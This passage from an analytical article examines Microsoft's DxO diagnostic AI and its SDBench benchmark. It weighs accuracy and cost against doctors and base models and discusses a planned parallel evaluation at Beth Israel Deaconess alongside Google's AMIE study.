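Nori and colleagues reviewed cases where DxO and o3 had disagreed, and said they often saw DxO look for evidence against its own theory and change course. They chose this case as a clear example. Over all 304 cases, the unconstrained panel raised o3's accuracy by only about three percentage points, so most cases can't have gone like this one.

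*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site DoNews, describes a similar example from the *Science* paper, with a newer model. For months, a patient had been falling over, had weak legs and bruised easily. The patient's gums bled and some teeth had fallen out. GPT-5 alone focused on the nerves, ordered a series of tests and gave an explanation that combined several factors but missed the cause. DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's gastric bypass, an operation that can reduce the absorption of nutrients, and a diet with little fruit. It suggested scurvy, a lack of vitamin C, and a blood test confirmed it.

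GPT-5, a newer model than o3, made much the same mistake. Medical textbooks cover scurvy, so the model's training almost certainly did too. But the model failed to go back to the symptoms that its first theory left unexplained. Dr. Challenger's role is to require that step.

### Checks on the Gatekeeper and the Judge

Language models run much of the benchmark, so mistakes by the Gatekeeper or lenient grading by the Judge could distort the scores. The researchers had doctors check both.

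A panel of doctors read 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, some real and some synthetic. They looked for clues to the diagnosis, results from tests that nobody had ordered, interpretations that went beyond the result, and decisive findings that appeared too soon. They flagged eight replies as possible problems but decided, after discussion, that none had revealed the diagnosis.

The eight flagged replies are 1.6% of the 508 reviewed. The doctors who took the test made about 14 requests per case, so if the faults are scattered at random, roughly one case in five would contain a flagged reply. That isn't alarming if the faults are as minor as the reviewers thought. But the reviewers couldn't establish whether the invented results were true, because nobody knows what a test would have shown in a patient who never had it.

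To check the Judge, Microsoft's own doctors independently marked 112 diagnoses. Half were DxO's answers to the 56 newest cases, and half were answers from the doctors who had taken the test, one for each case. When the researchers reduced every mark to right or wrong, the doctors' verdicts differed from the Judge's on five diagnoses.

The preprint reports this as Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two markers agree beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The formula is:

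kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The result was 0.70 for DxO's answers, which is good by the usual rules of thumb, and 0.87 for the human answers, which is very good. At first sight, the Judge seems to have been less reliable when it marked DxO's answers. That would be a concern, because the same o3 model powered both the Judge and DxO.

Most of that gap could come from the way kappa corrects for chance agreement, though. Suppose two markers each pass 90% of one set of answers. They would agree 82% of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 95% gives a kappa of 0.72. If they each pass 20% of another set, chance agreement is 68%, and the same 95% gives 0.84. DxO got most of its cases right and the human doctors got most of theirs wrong, so kappa would probably be lower for DxO even if the Judge marked both equally well.

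In four of the five disagreements, the doctors thought the Judge had marked a correct answer wrong, so there is no sign that o3 graded its own answers too leniently. Still, 112 answers is a small sample, and doctors outside Microsoft should repeat the exercise.

### What changed before *Science*, and what Microsoft has released

The researchers developed the panel mostly with the older GPT-4.1, then used o3 for the preprint's main results. The five roles are the same in DoNews's account of the published paper, so the researchers seem to have kept much of the system when they moved to GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

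The preprint used only the NEJM cases, published between 2017 and 2025. Microsoft's team could use 248 of them while developing DxO and kept the newest 56 hidden until the design was final. The *Science* paper adds the emergency set, which includes 325 patients, according to DoNews. Their records come from MIMIC, a research database of patient records with names and other identifying details removed. The records were collected at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital where Microsoft now plans to study DxO with patients.

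Dollar figures from the two versions need to be interpreted carefully. The 2025 bills all depend on one health system's 2023 prices, and a different price list would change every bill even if the doctors and models ordered the same tests.

Microsoft has now released the benchmark's code. *SDBench*, the project's web page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, provides the programs and written instructions for the Gatekeeper and the Judge, the cost-estimating step, and a simple diagnostic agent that runs on GPT-5 by default. Researchers need a licence from the journal to use the NEJM cases. To use the emergency set, they must complete training, obtain credentials from PhysioNet, which distributes medical research data, and sign a data use agreement. Five made-up cases are open to everyone, but Nori and colleagues include them for development, not for measuring how well a system diagnoses.

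The page doesn't provide the code for DxO itself, so another group would have to rebuild the five-role panel from the published description to check DxO's score. Small differences in the instructions could change the result.

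## Whether the study's results are a step toward medical superintelligence

Suleyman called DxO's results a step toward medical superintelligence in June 2025 and again in October 2026, when, as 박 reported, he called it an important one. He hasn't spelled out his reasoning. For the conclusion to follow from the *Science* study, roughly six things would have to be true:

1. DxO diagnosed the cases better than the doctors did.
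2. Those doctors are a fair stand-in for human medicine.
3. Software that does well on these cases will do well with patients.
4. DxO made the difference, rather than the base model inside it.
5. The better diagnoses cost no more than the doctors' diagnoses.
6. Diagnosis is a large enough part of the goal for progress there to count.

DxO's win over the doctors is hard to dispute, but it is much less clear that those doctors represent human medicine or that DxO deserves most of the credit. If OpenAI's models were mostly responsible for the result, Suleyman could still be right about AI in general, because the result would still be a step toward medical superintelligence, though not mainly Microsoft's.

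### The lead over the doctors

In the headline results, DxO running on GPT-5 diagnosed 83% of the NEJM cases correctly, compared with 36% for doctors who had textbooks and the internet and 22% for doctors who had neither. On the emergency cases, DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%. 박 also relays Microsoft's claim that DxO is up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors, a figure based on the doctors who couldn't look anything up. DxO was 2.3 times as accurate as the doctors who could, and 1.7 times as accurate as the doctors on the emergency cases.

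DxO's score covers all 304 NEJM cases, while the doctors attempted only the 56 newest. The comparison would be unfair to the doctors if those 56 were unusually hard, but Nori and colleagues found in the preprint that AI systems tended to do better on them than on the full set. Scoring DxO only on those cases would therefore probably widen its lead.

The sample of 56 cases is also small. By the usual 95% margin of error, a different set of 56 could have changed the doctors' score by up to 13 percentage points and DxO's by about 10. If both changes favoured the doctors, DxO would still score higher, at 73% to their 49%.

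Another possible problem is that Microsoft's team had access to most of the cases while designing DxO. Nori and colleagues explain on SDBench's web page that the published results combine the validation cases, which developers can consult as they work, with the test cases. In the preprint, 248 of the 304 were validation cases. Nobody retrained a model on them, but a team can keep adjusting its instructions to the model until they happen to suit those cases. DxO did about as well on the preprint's hidden test cases as on the rest, which is the best evidence that this didn't happen to any great extent.

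Memorisation is harder to rule out. The journal keeps its cases behind a paywall, but some may have been in a base model's training data, and a model that had memorised the diagnosis could go straight to the test that confirms it. Nori and colleagues point out that the journal published most of the 56 newest cases after their models' training data ended, and DxO kept its advantage on those 56 cases.

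That defence doesn't fully apply to the newer results. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, after the journal had published every case in the set, so its training text could include some of the 56. Still, prior exposure to the cases is a poor explanation for GPT-5.5's results. Working alone, it scored 72% on the NEJM cases, lower than the older GPT-5. The models also did about as well on the emergency records, which only researchers with credentials can download. The journal publishes a new case every week, so anyone with a licence could settle the question by testing a model on cases published after its release.

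### Generalists working alone

According to the preprint, Microsoft recruited 21 doctors for the original group. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were general hospital doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience. Each attempted about 36 cases. On average they spent 11.8 minutes on a case, asked about seven questions and ordered about seven tests. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study, which gave them little reason to spend longer on each one.

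The doctors averaged 19.9%. The best scored 41%, about twice what Suleyman's essay later gave as the limit for human doctors. Even that doctor did worse than GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which scored 49% with a short, simple prompt and spent less on tests. So the recruitment of weak doctors does not fully explain the AI's advantage.

But the doctors were doing work they would normally refer to specialists. Nori and colleagues give the example of a complex, undiagnosed cancer. A primary care doctor would normally suspect it and refer the patient to an oncologist, who would arrange the advanced tests and make the final diagnosis. In SDBench, the primary care doctor had to do all of it. The researchers acknowledge this and call their measure of human performance a "first-order approximation", though the title of the section where they discuss it includes the phrase "superhuman performance".

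Their defence is that no single doctor could master everything in the NEJM cases, a point Microsoft made when it first presented DxO. They leave open whether researchers should compare a language model with an individual doctor or with a hospital-like team.

The defence explains the result well, but it makes the result weaker evidence for superintelligence. If no individual doctor could reasonably be expected to pass the test, beating individuals at it shows little about how AI compares with human medicine, because doctors have long consulted one another on problems that one doctor cannot solve alone.

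Doctors who had textbooks and the internet scored 14 points higher than doctors who didn't, which gives some idea of how much working conditions matter. The difference is more than three times what DxO added to GPT-5. A phone call to a rheumatologist might well have added more, although nobody has measured that on these cases.

Microsoft could make a rough estimate of how a team of doctors would perform from data it already has. The 21 doctors in the preprint produced 764 diagnoses for 56 cases, or nearly 14 per case. The researchers could work out how often the most common answer was right, and how often at least one doctor had the right answer. Neither number would measure what a real team could do, because real colleagues share findings and argue, and these doctors were all generalists. But the analysis would help distinguish cases that most of the doctors missed from cases that all of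 them missed.

A lone generalist is the right comparison in one setting, the remote and poorly resourced places that Nori and colleagues mention, where clinicians may have no specialist to ask. For a patient at a rural clinic several hours from a hospital, it doesn't matter much that a team in Boston would have found the answer. Software that doubled the local doctor's accuracy would be very valuable there, as long as the clinic could carry out the tests the software ordered. In the Erdheim-Chester case, those included a biopsy from beside the kidney and a genetic test.

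The choice of cases may also have penalised doctors for habits that work well in ordinary practice. In the preprint, doctors who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, and so did models that spent more. Nori and colleagues say that weaker models made a "false economy" by considering too few diseases and never ordering the test that would have settled the diagnosis. That criticism is fair for cases selected for difficulty. But in a family practice, where most people with a headache have nothing more serious, a doctor who orders few tests is usually right to do so.

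### From test cases to patients

Neither DxO nor the doctors had to examine patients or look at scans, so the test left out a large part of diagnosis. The Gatekeeper supplied findings as text, which means someone had already looked at the CT images and described the thickened tissue. This format probably disadvantages doctors, who spend their careers looking at patients, more than a language model that works through text anyway.

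The lack of healthy people in the NEJM cases is a bigger problem. Nori and colleagues say that none of the patients were healthy or had a harmless condition, so they couldn't measure how often DxO would diagnose a disease the patient didn't have.

Suppose 1,000 people see their doctor about tiredness, and five of them have a serious, rare disease. One program catches four of the five, or 80%, which is close to DxO's score. If it also wrongly suspects the disease in 5% of the other 995, it will send about 50 people without it for further tests, and only four of the 54 people it flags will have the disease. A second program that catches the same four but wrongly suspects only 0.5% of the others will flag about nine people. Doctors might be glad to have the second program and would soon learn to ignore the first. Both would get the same score on a benchmark that contained only the five sick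 patients.

DxO's design could make false alarms more likely, because Microsoft developed it on cases where there was always something to find. Dr. Challenger, the role that looks for reasons to doubt the leading diagnosis, is useful when the obvious answer is wrong but could lead to unnecessary tests and worry when it is right. Dr. Stewardship might prevent this, but there is no way to tell from the NEJM cases.

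The emergency results partly address this objection. The 325 patients in that set came to an emergency department for various ordinary reasons, and DxO still scored 80%. A system that was good only at diagnosing rare and unusual diseases would have done much worse. But the hospital admitted these patients, so a doctor had already decided that they were ill enough to stay. The set leaves out people who were sent home, whose cases would reveal the most about false alarms.

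In his 2025 interview with Kantrowitz, Suleyman predicted that DxO would almost certainly do better on everyday complaints than on the journal's cases. The set allows a first check of that prediction, and DxO scored slightly lower on the emergency cases than on the NEJM cases. It scored 80% and 83% respectively on GPT-5, and about 85% and almost 87% on GPT-5.5. Doctors did better on the ordinary cases, scoring 47% compared with 36% on the NEJM cases.

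The quality of the records may have lowered DxO's score. Nori and colleagues describe the emergency cases as closer in form to discharge summaries, the reports that hospitals write when patients leave. Those are usually much shorter than the journal's articles, so the Gatekeeper probably had to invent more of the test results. The reference diagnosis is also less reliable. The journal prints cases that its experts have worked through at length, whereas a discharge summary gives the ward team's conclusion, which is sometimes wrong. If the hospital misdiagnosed some of the 325 patients, a correct diagnosis would lose marks in those cases.

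A discharge summary has another drawback as a test. Its author knows how the case turned out and will tend to include the symptoms that mattered and leave out those that didn't, which gives the reader help that the doctor who first saw the patient didn't have.

The doctors' score of 47% is surprisingly low for fairly ordinary hospital admissions. If generalists misdiagnosed more than half of such patients, hospitals would have noticed by now, so the test must be harder for doctors than their work is. They can't see the patient, they have to commit to one answer, and the Judge fails an answer that names the right kind of disease but the wrong cause. On a ward, a doctor can start treatment for the most likely explanation and see by the next morning whether it is working. The 33-point gap therefore partly reflects diagnostic skill and partly how well doctors and the software cope with SDBench.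 Separating the two would require testing doctors and software on patients.

Other researchers have found something similar without using SDBench. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covers an April study in *Science* by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess. They gave an OpenAI reasoning model a series of tasks, including real cases from the hospital's emergency department, and graded its diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission. The model matched the doctors and often beat them. This makes it less likely that Microsoft's result is a quirk of its benchmark.

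The support isn't entirely independent, though, because Microsoft's emergency records also come from Beth Israel Deaconess. Both studies depend on how the staff of one Boston teaching hospital treat patients and write notes. A model could do well on those notes and less well on hurried ones from an understaffed hospital.

Microsoft has not claimed that these results are enough to deploy DxO. King told Fortune (2025) that the company was committed to "rigorous safety testing, clinical validation, and regulatory reviews". According to Сизов, he told TechCrunch in October 2026 that the technology is ready for evaluation in real conditions. The study supports that modest claim, since a system that does this well on paper deserves a trial.

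### What DxO adds to the base model

GPT-5 alone, with a short, simple prompt, diagnosed 78.9% of the NEJM cases, about 43 percentage points more than the doctors did. DxO's five roles added about four points to that lead.

The proportions vary a lot with the base model. Сизов gives the scores for two other base models, which are in the table for comparison with the 36% achieved by doctors who had references.

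| Base model | Score alone | Score with DxO | Share of the lead over the doctors due to the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Almost 69% | About 10 of 33 points |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83% | About 43 of 47 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | Almost 87% | About 36 of 51 points |

DxO helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper Google model, more than it helped either OpenAI model. But Gemini 2.5 Flash with DxO still did worse than GPT-5 with only a few lines of instructions. A hospital using Gemini 2.5 Flash would have gotten better diagnoses by switching to GPT-5 than by adding DxO.

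DxO works with any model, which makes switching easier, but hospitals still have good reason to keep switching when the differences between models are larger than the improvement from DxO. This weakens Nori and colleagues' suggestion in the preprint that, because DxO works with any model, hospitals that use it won't have to "version chase", or keep moving to each new release.

Four points on 304 cases is about 13 patients. In the preprint, DxO raised the o3 model's accuracy by 3.3 points, or ten patients, which was not statistically significant, though the gains for nearly all the other models were. The average gain across the tested models was 11 points, so DxO almost certainly improves accuracy on hard cases, but it is less certain how much it improves the accuracy of a very good model.

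GPT-5.5 is the awkward exception, since it gained 15 points. It also did worse than GPT-5 when both worked alone, which is strange for a newer model. Nori and colleagues offered a possible explanation in 2025, before GPT-5.5 existed. They suspected that a model given a simple prompt reverts to behavior from its training as a general assistant, and that DxO overrides this. GPT-5.5 may have been able to solve those cases without DxO but stopped investigating too early. If so, DxO used ability that the model already had. That is useful, but a better prompt might have recovered some of that ability without a panel of five.

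DxO made almost no difference on the emergency cases, the more ordinary of the two sets. GPT-5 was about as accurate and as expensive without it, and GPT-5.5 scored around 85% with or without it. So practically all of the lead over the doctors on these cases came from OpenAI's models.

Microsoft's researchers replied to TechCrunch that gains in accuracy shrink as models approach the theoretical maximum. A spokesperson added that DxO helps with the broader problem of improving accuracy and cost together. The researchers' explanation is reasonable for the emergency cases, where errors in the records may put the highest achievable score well below 100%. It is weaker for GPT-5 on the NEJM cases, where GPT-5 alone had room to improve, since GPT-5.5 with DxO scored about eight points higher. A ceiling on accuracy also doesn't explain why DxO didn't make the emergency diagnoses cheaper.

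Yusuf Yeşil, a doctor who runs a health-AI site, reached much the same view on the day the study came out. He wrote in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026) that orchestration raises accuracy on complex cases but "foundational models still do the heavy lifting". His site advertises products and services, so he has a commercial interest in the field, but the scores support his view.

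Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.5, so the study's scores are out of date as a measure of what the best AI can do, and probably too low. DxO's contribution with these newer models is harder to guess. If they follow the pattern of GPT-5, it has shrunk further, but if they follow that of GPT-5.5, the panel may still be worth having. Other groups can use the benchmark's code to test the new models alone, but they would have to rebuild DxO to test the models with it.

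### Accuracy and cost

Nori told Reuters that his team was also measuring "how judiciously and carefully" the system investigates a case. Reuters reported that diagnosis costs less when DxO plans it than when doctors do, which is true of some versions of DxO but not of the one that produced the headline result.

The version that scored 83% had an average bill of $5,431, 15% more than the doctors' $4,725. Two other versions were nearly as accurate and cost far less. The last column of the table shows the amount spent per correct diagnosis, which is the average bill divided by the share of cases solved.

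| | Accuracy on NEJM cases | Average bill | Spending per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 36.1% | $4,725 | About $13,100 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | About $8,400 | About $10,600 |
| DxO, most accurate version | 83.2% | $5,431 | About $6,500 |
| DxO, cheaper version | 80.9% | $2,241 | About $2,800 |
| DxO, cheapest version | 79.6% | $1,303 | About $1,600 |

Сизов describes the cost figures as the price of running the AI, but they are SDBench's simulated charges for visits and tests.

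The cheaper versions are more impressive than the headline version. The cheapest was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 alone at less than a sixth of the cost, and more than twice as accurate as the doctors at little more than a quarter of their cost. This is the best evidence that DxO itself is useful, and it supports the spokesperson's point about cost. 박 relays Microsoft's claim that DxO cuts the estimated cost to a half or a third, which is roughly true of the two cheaper versions when compared with the doctors.

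Going from the cheaper version to the most accurate one adds $3,190 to each patient's bill and solves 2.3 more cases in every hundred, or about $139,000 for each extra correct diagnosis. A health system might think that worth paying for a treatable cancer in a young patient. It would be hard to justify as a routine setting, especially since 2.3 points on this test is only seven cases and could easily be due to chance.

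GPT-5's bill of $8,400 is a fairly easy figure to beat. In the preprint, the prompt for models working alone told them to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, but didn't mention money. DxO has a role dedicated to saving money. If Microsoft used a similar prompt for GPT-5, adding a sentence that asked the model to be economical might achieve some of the same saving.

In Microsoft's 2025 announcement, King and Nori wrote that DxO diagnosed up to 85% of the cases and, in the next sentence, that it reached the right diagnosis more cost-effectively than doctors. The version that scored 85% had an average bill of $7,184, more than twice the doctors' $2,963. Another version scored 80% and cost about 20% less than the doctors. A reader could easily have thought that one version achieved both the 85% score and the saving. Even the more expensive version did better than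 the doctors by the measure in the table's last column, because the doctors got so few cases right, but most people wouldn't call that cheaper.

The October figures are better. The cheap versions of DxO are only slightly less accurate, so a hospital no longer has to choose between a very accurate version and an affordable one, at least in simulation.

### Treatment and coordination

Microsoft's definition of medical superintelligence covers every stage of care, but DxO's task ended with the diagnosis and did not include choosing a drug or arranging a follow-up appointment.

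SDBench gives every correct diagnosis the same mark, although some illnesses require much more care afterward than others. The patient with scurvy needed little more than the diagnosis, because vitamin C is cheap and any doctor can prescribe it. The patient with Erdheim-Chester disease would need specialists, long-term treatment with drugs that require monitoring, and someone to coordinate the care of her heart, kidneys and hormones.

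The Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess researchers also tested OpenAI's model on decisions about managing patients' care, and Michigan Public reported that it excelled at those too. That supports the general idea that a model good at diagnosis may also be good at treatment. It doesn't support DxO in particular, because the researchers tested a model and not Microsoft's panel.

The results are a step toward medical superintelligence in a limited sense. AI has become very good at diagnosing patients from written cases, which any system that met Microsoft's definition would need to do. Most of the progress on accuracy came from the base models. DxO's clearest contribution was to get similar accuracy on hard cases for much less money, which matters to a health system but isn't what "superintelligence" brings to mind. The study provides no evidence about coordination.

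Microsoft told Fortune that it sees the technology as a "complement to doctors and other health professionals", but the preprint also did not test doctors using DxO. It only compared doctors with DxO. Doctors using it might have scored higher than either if they had caught its mistakes, or lower than DxO alone if they had overruled it when it was right.

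## The planned study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center

Microsoft's next test of DxO will involve patients instead of written cases. Doctors will treat the patients as they would have anyway, so the study should pose little risk to them but can't show whether DxO makes anyone healthier.

### What Microsoft has said about the study

The details reported so far come from Microsoft, not the hospital. King gave TechCrunch the fullest account. As Сизов relays it, patients will go through the usual steps, from triage (sorting people by how urgently they need help) to treatment and the decision about whether they can safely go home. Patients who agree will also talk to DxO. Microsoft and its partners will then compare DxO's recommendations with the doctors'.

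EconoTimes adds that the doctors will make their assessments independently, which presumably means without seeing DxO's. It describes the study as prospective, meaning researchers enrol patients first and collect data during their care, so nobody can pick cases after learning how they turned out. The design is a parallel evaluation, in which patients receive their usual care while researchers record an AI's assessment alongside it.

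It is less clear where in the hospital this will happen. According to KSL, the study will test how well DxO triages patients in emergency department waiting rooms. King told TechCrunch that it would cover two kinds of setting, but Сизов's Ukrainian text uses the same term for both. One of them is almost certainly urgent care, the American name for prompt treatment of problems that can't wait for a routine appointment but aren't life-threatening. Сизов's article also places Google's AMIE study in emergency departments, though it took place at urgent care appointments, so the translation mixes up the two at least once.

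Triage would be a new task for DxO. SDBench scored the final diagnosis, which a triage nurse often doesn't need. A man with crushing chest pain goes to the front of the queue whether he is having a heart attack or has a torn aorta, and a correct diagnosis that takes forty questions may come too late to help him. DxO could therefore be excellent at one task and mediocre at the other.

In the *Science* results, DxO asked for more of the patient's medical background before it chose any tests, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). This is encouraging for use in a waiting room, where most of what software can do is ask questions.

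King expects the study to be the largest of its kind. Press accounts don't give the number of patients or the outcomes the researchers will measure, and Microsoft has given no start date. The AMIE study, the closest precedent, had about 100 patients, so a few hundred might be enough to make this study the largest.

The missing outcomes matter more than the missing number, because researchers who decide what counts as success after seeing the data can choose whatever looks best. The AMIE team guarded against this by registering its design on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. A registry entry is also the natural place for Microsoft and the hospital to set out their design.

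The study also follows up on Microsoft's statements in mid-2025, when King and Nori conceded that DxO needed more testing on everyday complaints and King promised clinical validation. Nearly 16 months later, the company has a named hospital and an outline of a design. An urgent care clinic would be a good place to find everyday complaints. An emergency waiting room would also have many, along with patients whom doctors send home, a group missing from both of SDBench's sets.

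### What a parallel evaluation can measure

The most useful result would be DxO's accuracy on patients who weren't chosen because their cases were interesting. Some will describe their symptoms badly, some will have two problems at once, and many will have nothing serious. Reviewers can also check the conversations for unsafe advice, such as telling someone with signs of a stroke to rest until tomorrow. The researchers will also learn how many patients are willing to talk to the software and how many quit partway through.

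The patients who take part won't be typical. Begeek's *DxO* (2026), an article on a French technology site, also reports that only patients who consent will talk to the AI. Someone who is confused, struggling to breathe or in severe pain may be unable to consent, let alone answer a long series of questions. A mistake would matter most for these patients, but the study could easily end up with very few of them.

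DxO's method doesn't fit neatly into the study design either. On SDBench, the Gatekeeper supplied a result, real or invented, for every test requested. In a hospital, DxO can't get a CT result unless the doctors order the scan.

The researchers could let DxO work from the conversation alone, which would be fine for triage but would leave out much of what Microsoft built it to do. Or they could give it the results of the tests the doctors order. DxO would then benefit from the doctors' judgement about what to test, and the doctors would deserve some of the credit for a correct diagnosis.

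The study can't confirm the savings DxO achieved in simulation. Researchers can add up the price of the tests it would have ordered, but they can't find out whether those tests would have led it to the right diagnosis.

Keeping the two assessments independent will also take some care. After answering DxO's questions, a patient may give the doctor a much tidier story than she would have otherwise, or may repeat DxO's diagnosis. The doctor's assessment would then depend partly on DxO. The researchers could limit this by not showing patients DxO's conclusions, or by choosing at random whether the doctor or DxO goes first.

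The study can't measure whether DxO improves patients' outcomes, because DxO isn't supposed to affect their care. If it correctly identifies 50 illnesses that the doctors missed, those 50 patients still get the care their doctors chose. It would often be reasonable to guess that they would have done better with the right diagnosis, but a doctor might have ignored the advice, acted on it too late, or ordered a risky test because of it.

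Suppose DxO suspects a blood clot in the lungs of a man whose doctor is about to send him home. A researcher who notices this has to make an exception and speak up, and from then on the man no longer receives usual care. The study needs a rule, fixed in advance, for when staff will step in, and it should save both assessments before they do.

### When DxO and the doctor disagree

A doctor might attribute a woman's chest pain to heartburn when DxO's diagnosis is a clot in the lungs. At least one diagnosis must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which, and both would be wrong if she had strained a muscle. Agreement wouldn't prove a diagnosis correct either, because a model trained on what doctors have written may repeat some of their mistakes.

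If the researchers only counted how often DxO agreed with the doctors, they would be treating the doctors as always right. DxO could then match them at best, and would be marked wrong each time it identified something they had missed.

So the study needs a reference diagnosis that comes from neither of them, and researchers usually get one by waiting. Over the following weeks, a biopsy result may come back, an antibiotic may work, or the patient may return much worse and a doctor may order a scan. The AMIE researchers waited eight weeks after each appointment, then took the final diagnosis from the patient's chart.

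This method favours the doctors, because what ends up in the chart depends partly on what the first doctor decided to look for. If the woman's doctor is confident that she has heartburn and doesn't scan her, a small clot might dissolve without anyone noticing. Eight weeks later the chart would still list heartburn, and the researchers would mark DxO wrong. Statisticians call this verification bias, which occurs when the opinion being evaluated influences which patients get the definitive test.

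Charts also don't show what happens to patients who go to another hospital, and many complaints clear up before anyone diagnoses them. The researchers could telephone patients and request records from elsewhere. They could also ask specialists to settle disputed cases without knowing which assessment came from DxO, and allow them to answer "no firm diagnosis".

Triage is easier to check than diagnosis. Medical records usually show whether a patient needed surgery, intensive care or an urgent drug within a day or two, even if the doctors never agreed on what the illness was.

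### How many alarms would be right

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people in a waiting room talk to DxO, and 50 of them have a dangerous condition, such as a heart attack. DxO raises an alarm for 96% of those 50 and a false alarm for 20% of the other 950.

| | Dangerous condition | No dangerous condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 48 | 190 | 238 |
| No alarm | 2 | 760 | 762 |
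| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

DxO has caught nearly every dangerous case, yet only 48 of its 238 alarms are right, or about one in five.

That could still be very useful, depending on what an alarm leads to. If a nurse spends two minutes taking a second look, it is reasonable to accept 190 false alarms to find 48 people in danger. If every alarm leads to a CT scan, the hospital will scan 190 people unnecessarily, and everyone else will wait longer.

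The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the setting. If DxO performed exactly as well in an urgent care clinic where only five patients in 1,000 have a dangerous condition, it would raise about five correct alarms and 199 false ones, so about one alarm in 40 would be right. The researchers should report the two settings separately, because a single figure would hide this difference.

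The example also shows roughly how large the study needs to be. Even with 1,000 patients, the 96% is based on only 50 people. With the usual 95% margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 86% to over 99%. A study of this size therefore couldn't reliably distinguish software that misses one dangerous case in seven from software that misses one in 200. Both settings together would probably need several thousand patients.

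Doctors and triage nurses also miss things and raise false alarms. An advantage of a parallel evaluation is that it can measure their errors on the same patients, since a figure like "one alarm in five" means little without the same figure for the staff.

### Two earlier studies involving the hospital

Beth Israel Deaconess has already taken part in two diagnostic AI studies published this year. Peter Brodeur, a researcher there, was the first author of both.

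The first is the April study in *Science* that Michigan Public covered, in which an OpenAI model often beat doctors. The model was o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and the emergency cases came from the charts of 76 patients, according to the blog of M3 Global Research, which surveys doctors. Across the study's reasoning tasks, the model's answers included the right diagnosis or a close equivalent about 80% of the time. The Public's Radio reported in *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors* that the model did better overall than two experienced physicians on the emergency cases.

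Two doctors provide only weak evidence about doctors in general, and with 76 patients, each case changes the score by more than one percentage point. The result is still relevant to the new study because the researchers graded the model at triage as well as later. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), an epocrates summary for clinicians, describes such models as promising for second opinions early in care, when little information is available. It recommends treating them as aids until prospective studies confirm the results.

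In a waiting room, though, DxO would have to get the information from the patient, whereas the older model could read what the emergency staff had already asked and written down.

Google's AMIE did talk to patients, as Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. Between April and November 2025, patients with an urgent care appointment at the hospital's primary care practice chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before they saw a clinician. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general Google model with no extra medical training.

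A doctor watched every chat over a video call and corrected any errors afterwards. The doctor had to stop the chat if the patient asked, if the conversation itself badly upset the patient, or if there was a risk of harm. No doctor had to stop a chat. Doctors corrected or added to as many as six chats, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the version in *The Lancet*. The preprint counted 100 patients, not 98.

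Zero stops in 98 chats is somewhat reassuring. But even if AMIE caused a stop in 3% of chats, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 98.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. These figures can't be compared with DxO's 83% on the NEJM cases, because SDBench accepts only one answer and the illnesses in the NEJM cases were much more unusual.

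Three evaluators then rated the diagnoses and treatment plans without knowing whether they came from AMIE or the clinicians. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. This qualifies the SDBench result, in which doctors spent more than the cheaper versions of DxO, although AMIE is a different system and was not designed to save money.

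The study was so small that it could easily have missed a moderate gap, so "no significant difference" doesn't mean that AMIE and the clinicians were equally good. The clinicians had also received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the appointment, which may have made their own diagnoses better or worse. Microsoft plans to keep the two assessments independent, which avoids this problem and should make its comparison cleaner in that respect.

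The AMIE patients were also a rather select group. Each had a single complaint that clinic staff had already judged not to be an emergency. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone seeking help for their mental health. Participants had to speak English as their main language, use the clinic's website and own a computer, not just a phone. Recruitment was slow, and halfway through the researchers doubled the payment from $25 to $50. Willing participants are much harder to find in an emergency department on a Friday night, the setting King mentioned to TechCrunch.

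Google's announcement of the *Lancet* paper, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), emphasizes the patient-physician relationship instead. Patients did report high satisfaction, and clinicians said the summaries helped them prepare. But every patient in the study used AMIE, so there was no comparison group to show whether the relationship would have been just as good without it.

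### From simulation to a randomised trial

Developers of medical AI tend to start with tests that can't hurt anyone, then involve patients more directly if the results remain good. The Boston study falls about halfway along this progression.

| Stage | Example | Cases or patients | Does the AI's advice reach the treating doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | DxO on SDBench | 304 NEJM cases and 325 emergency cases | No |
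| Old records | The April study in *Science* | 76 emergency patients | No |
| Parallel evaluation | DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess | Not disclosed | No, except in an emergency |
| Supervised use | AMIE at the hospital's clinic | 98 | Yes |

The boundaries aren't strict. SDBench's emergency cases are old records that Microsoft's researchers turned into a simulation. Google went from simulation to supervised use without a separate parallel evaluation. Its *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) compared AMIE with primary care doctors on 149 scenarios in which trained actors played the patients. The paper cautioned that this setup wasn't representative of ordinary practice, even by telemedicine. About 15 months later, AMIE was first used with real patients, in Boston.

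A parallel evaluation is still a sensible precaution, because it would show how often DxO raises false alarms before any doctor acts on one. ICT&health argues against relying on simulations alone, citing earlier research in which general-purpose chatbots diagnosed poorly.

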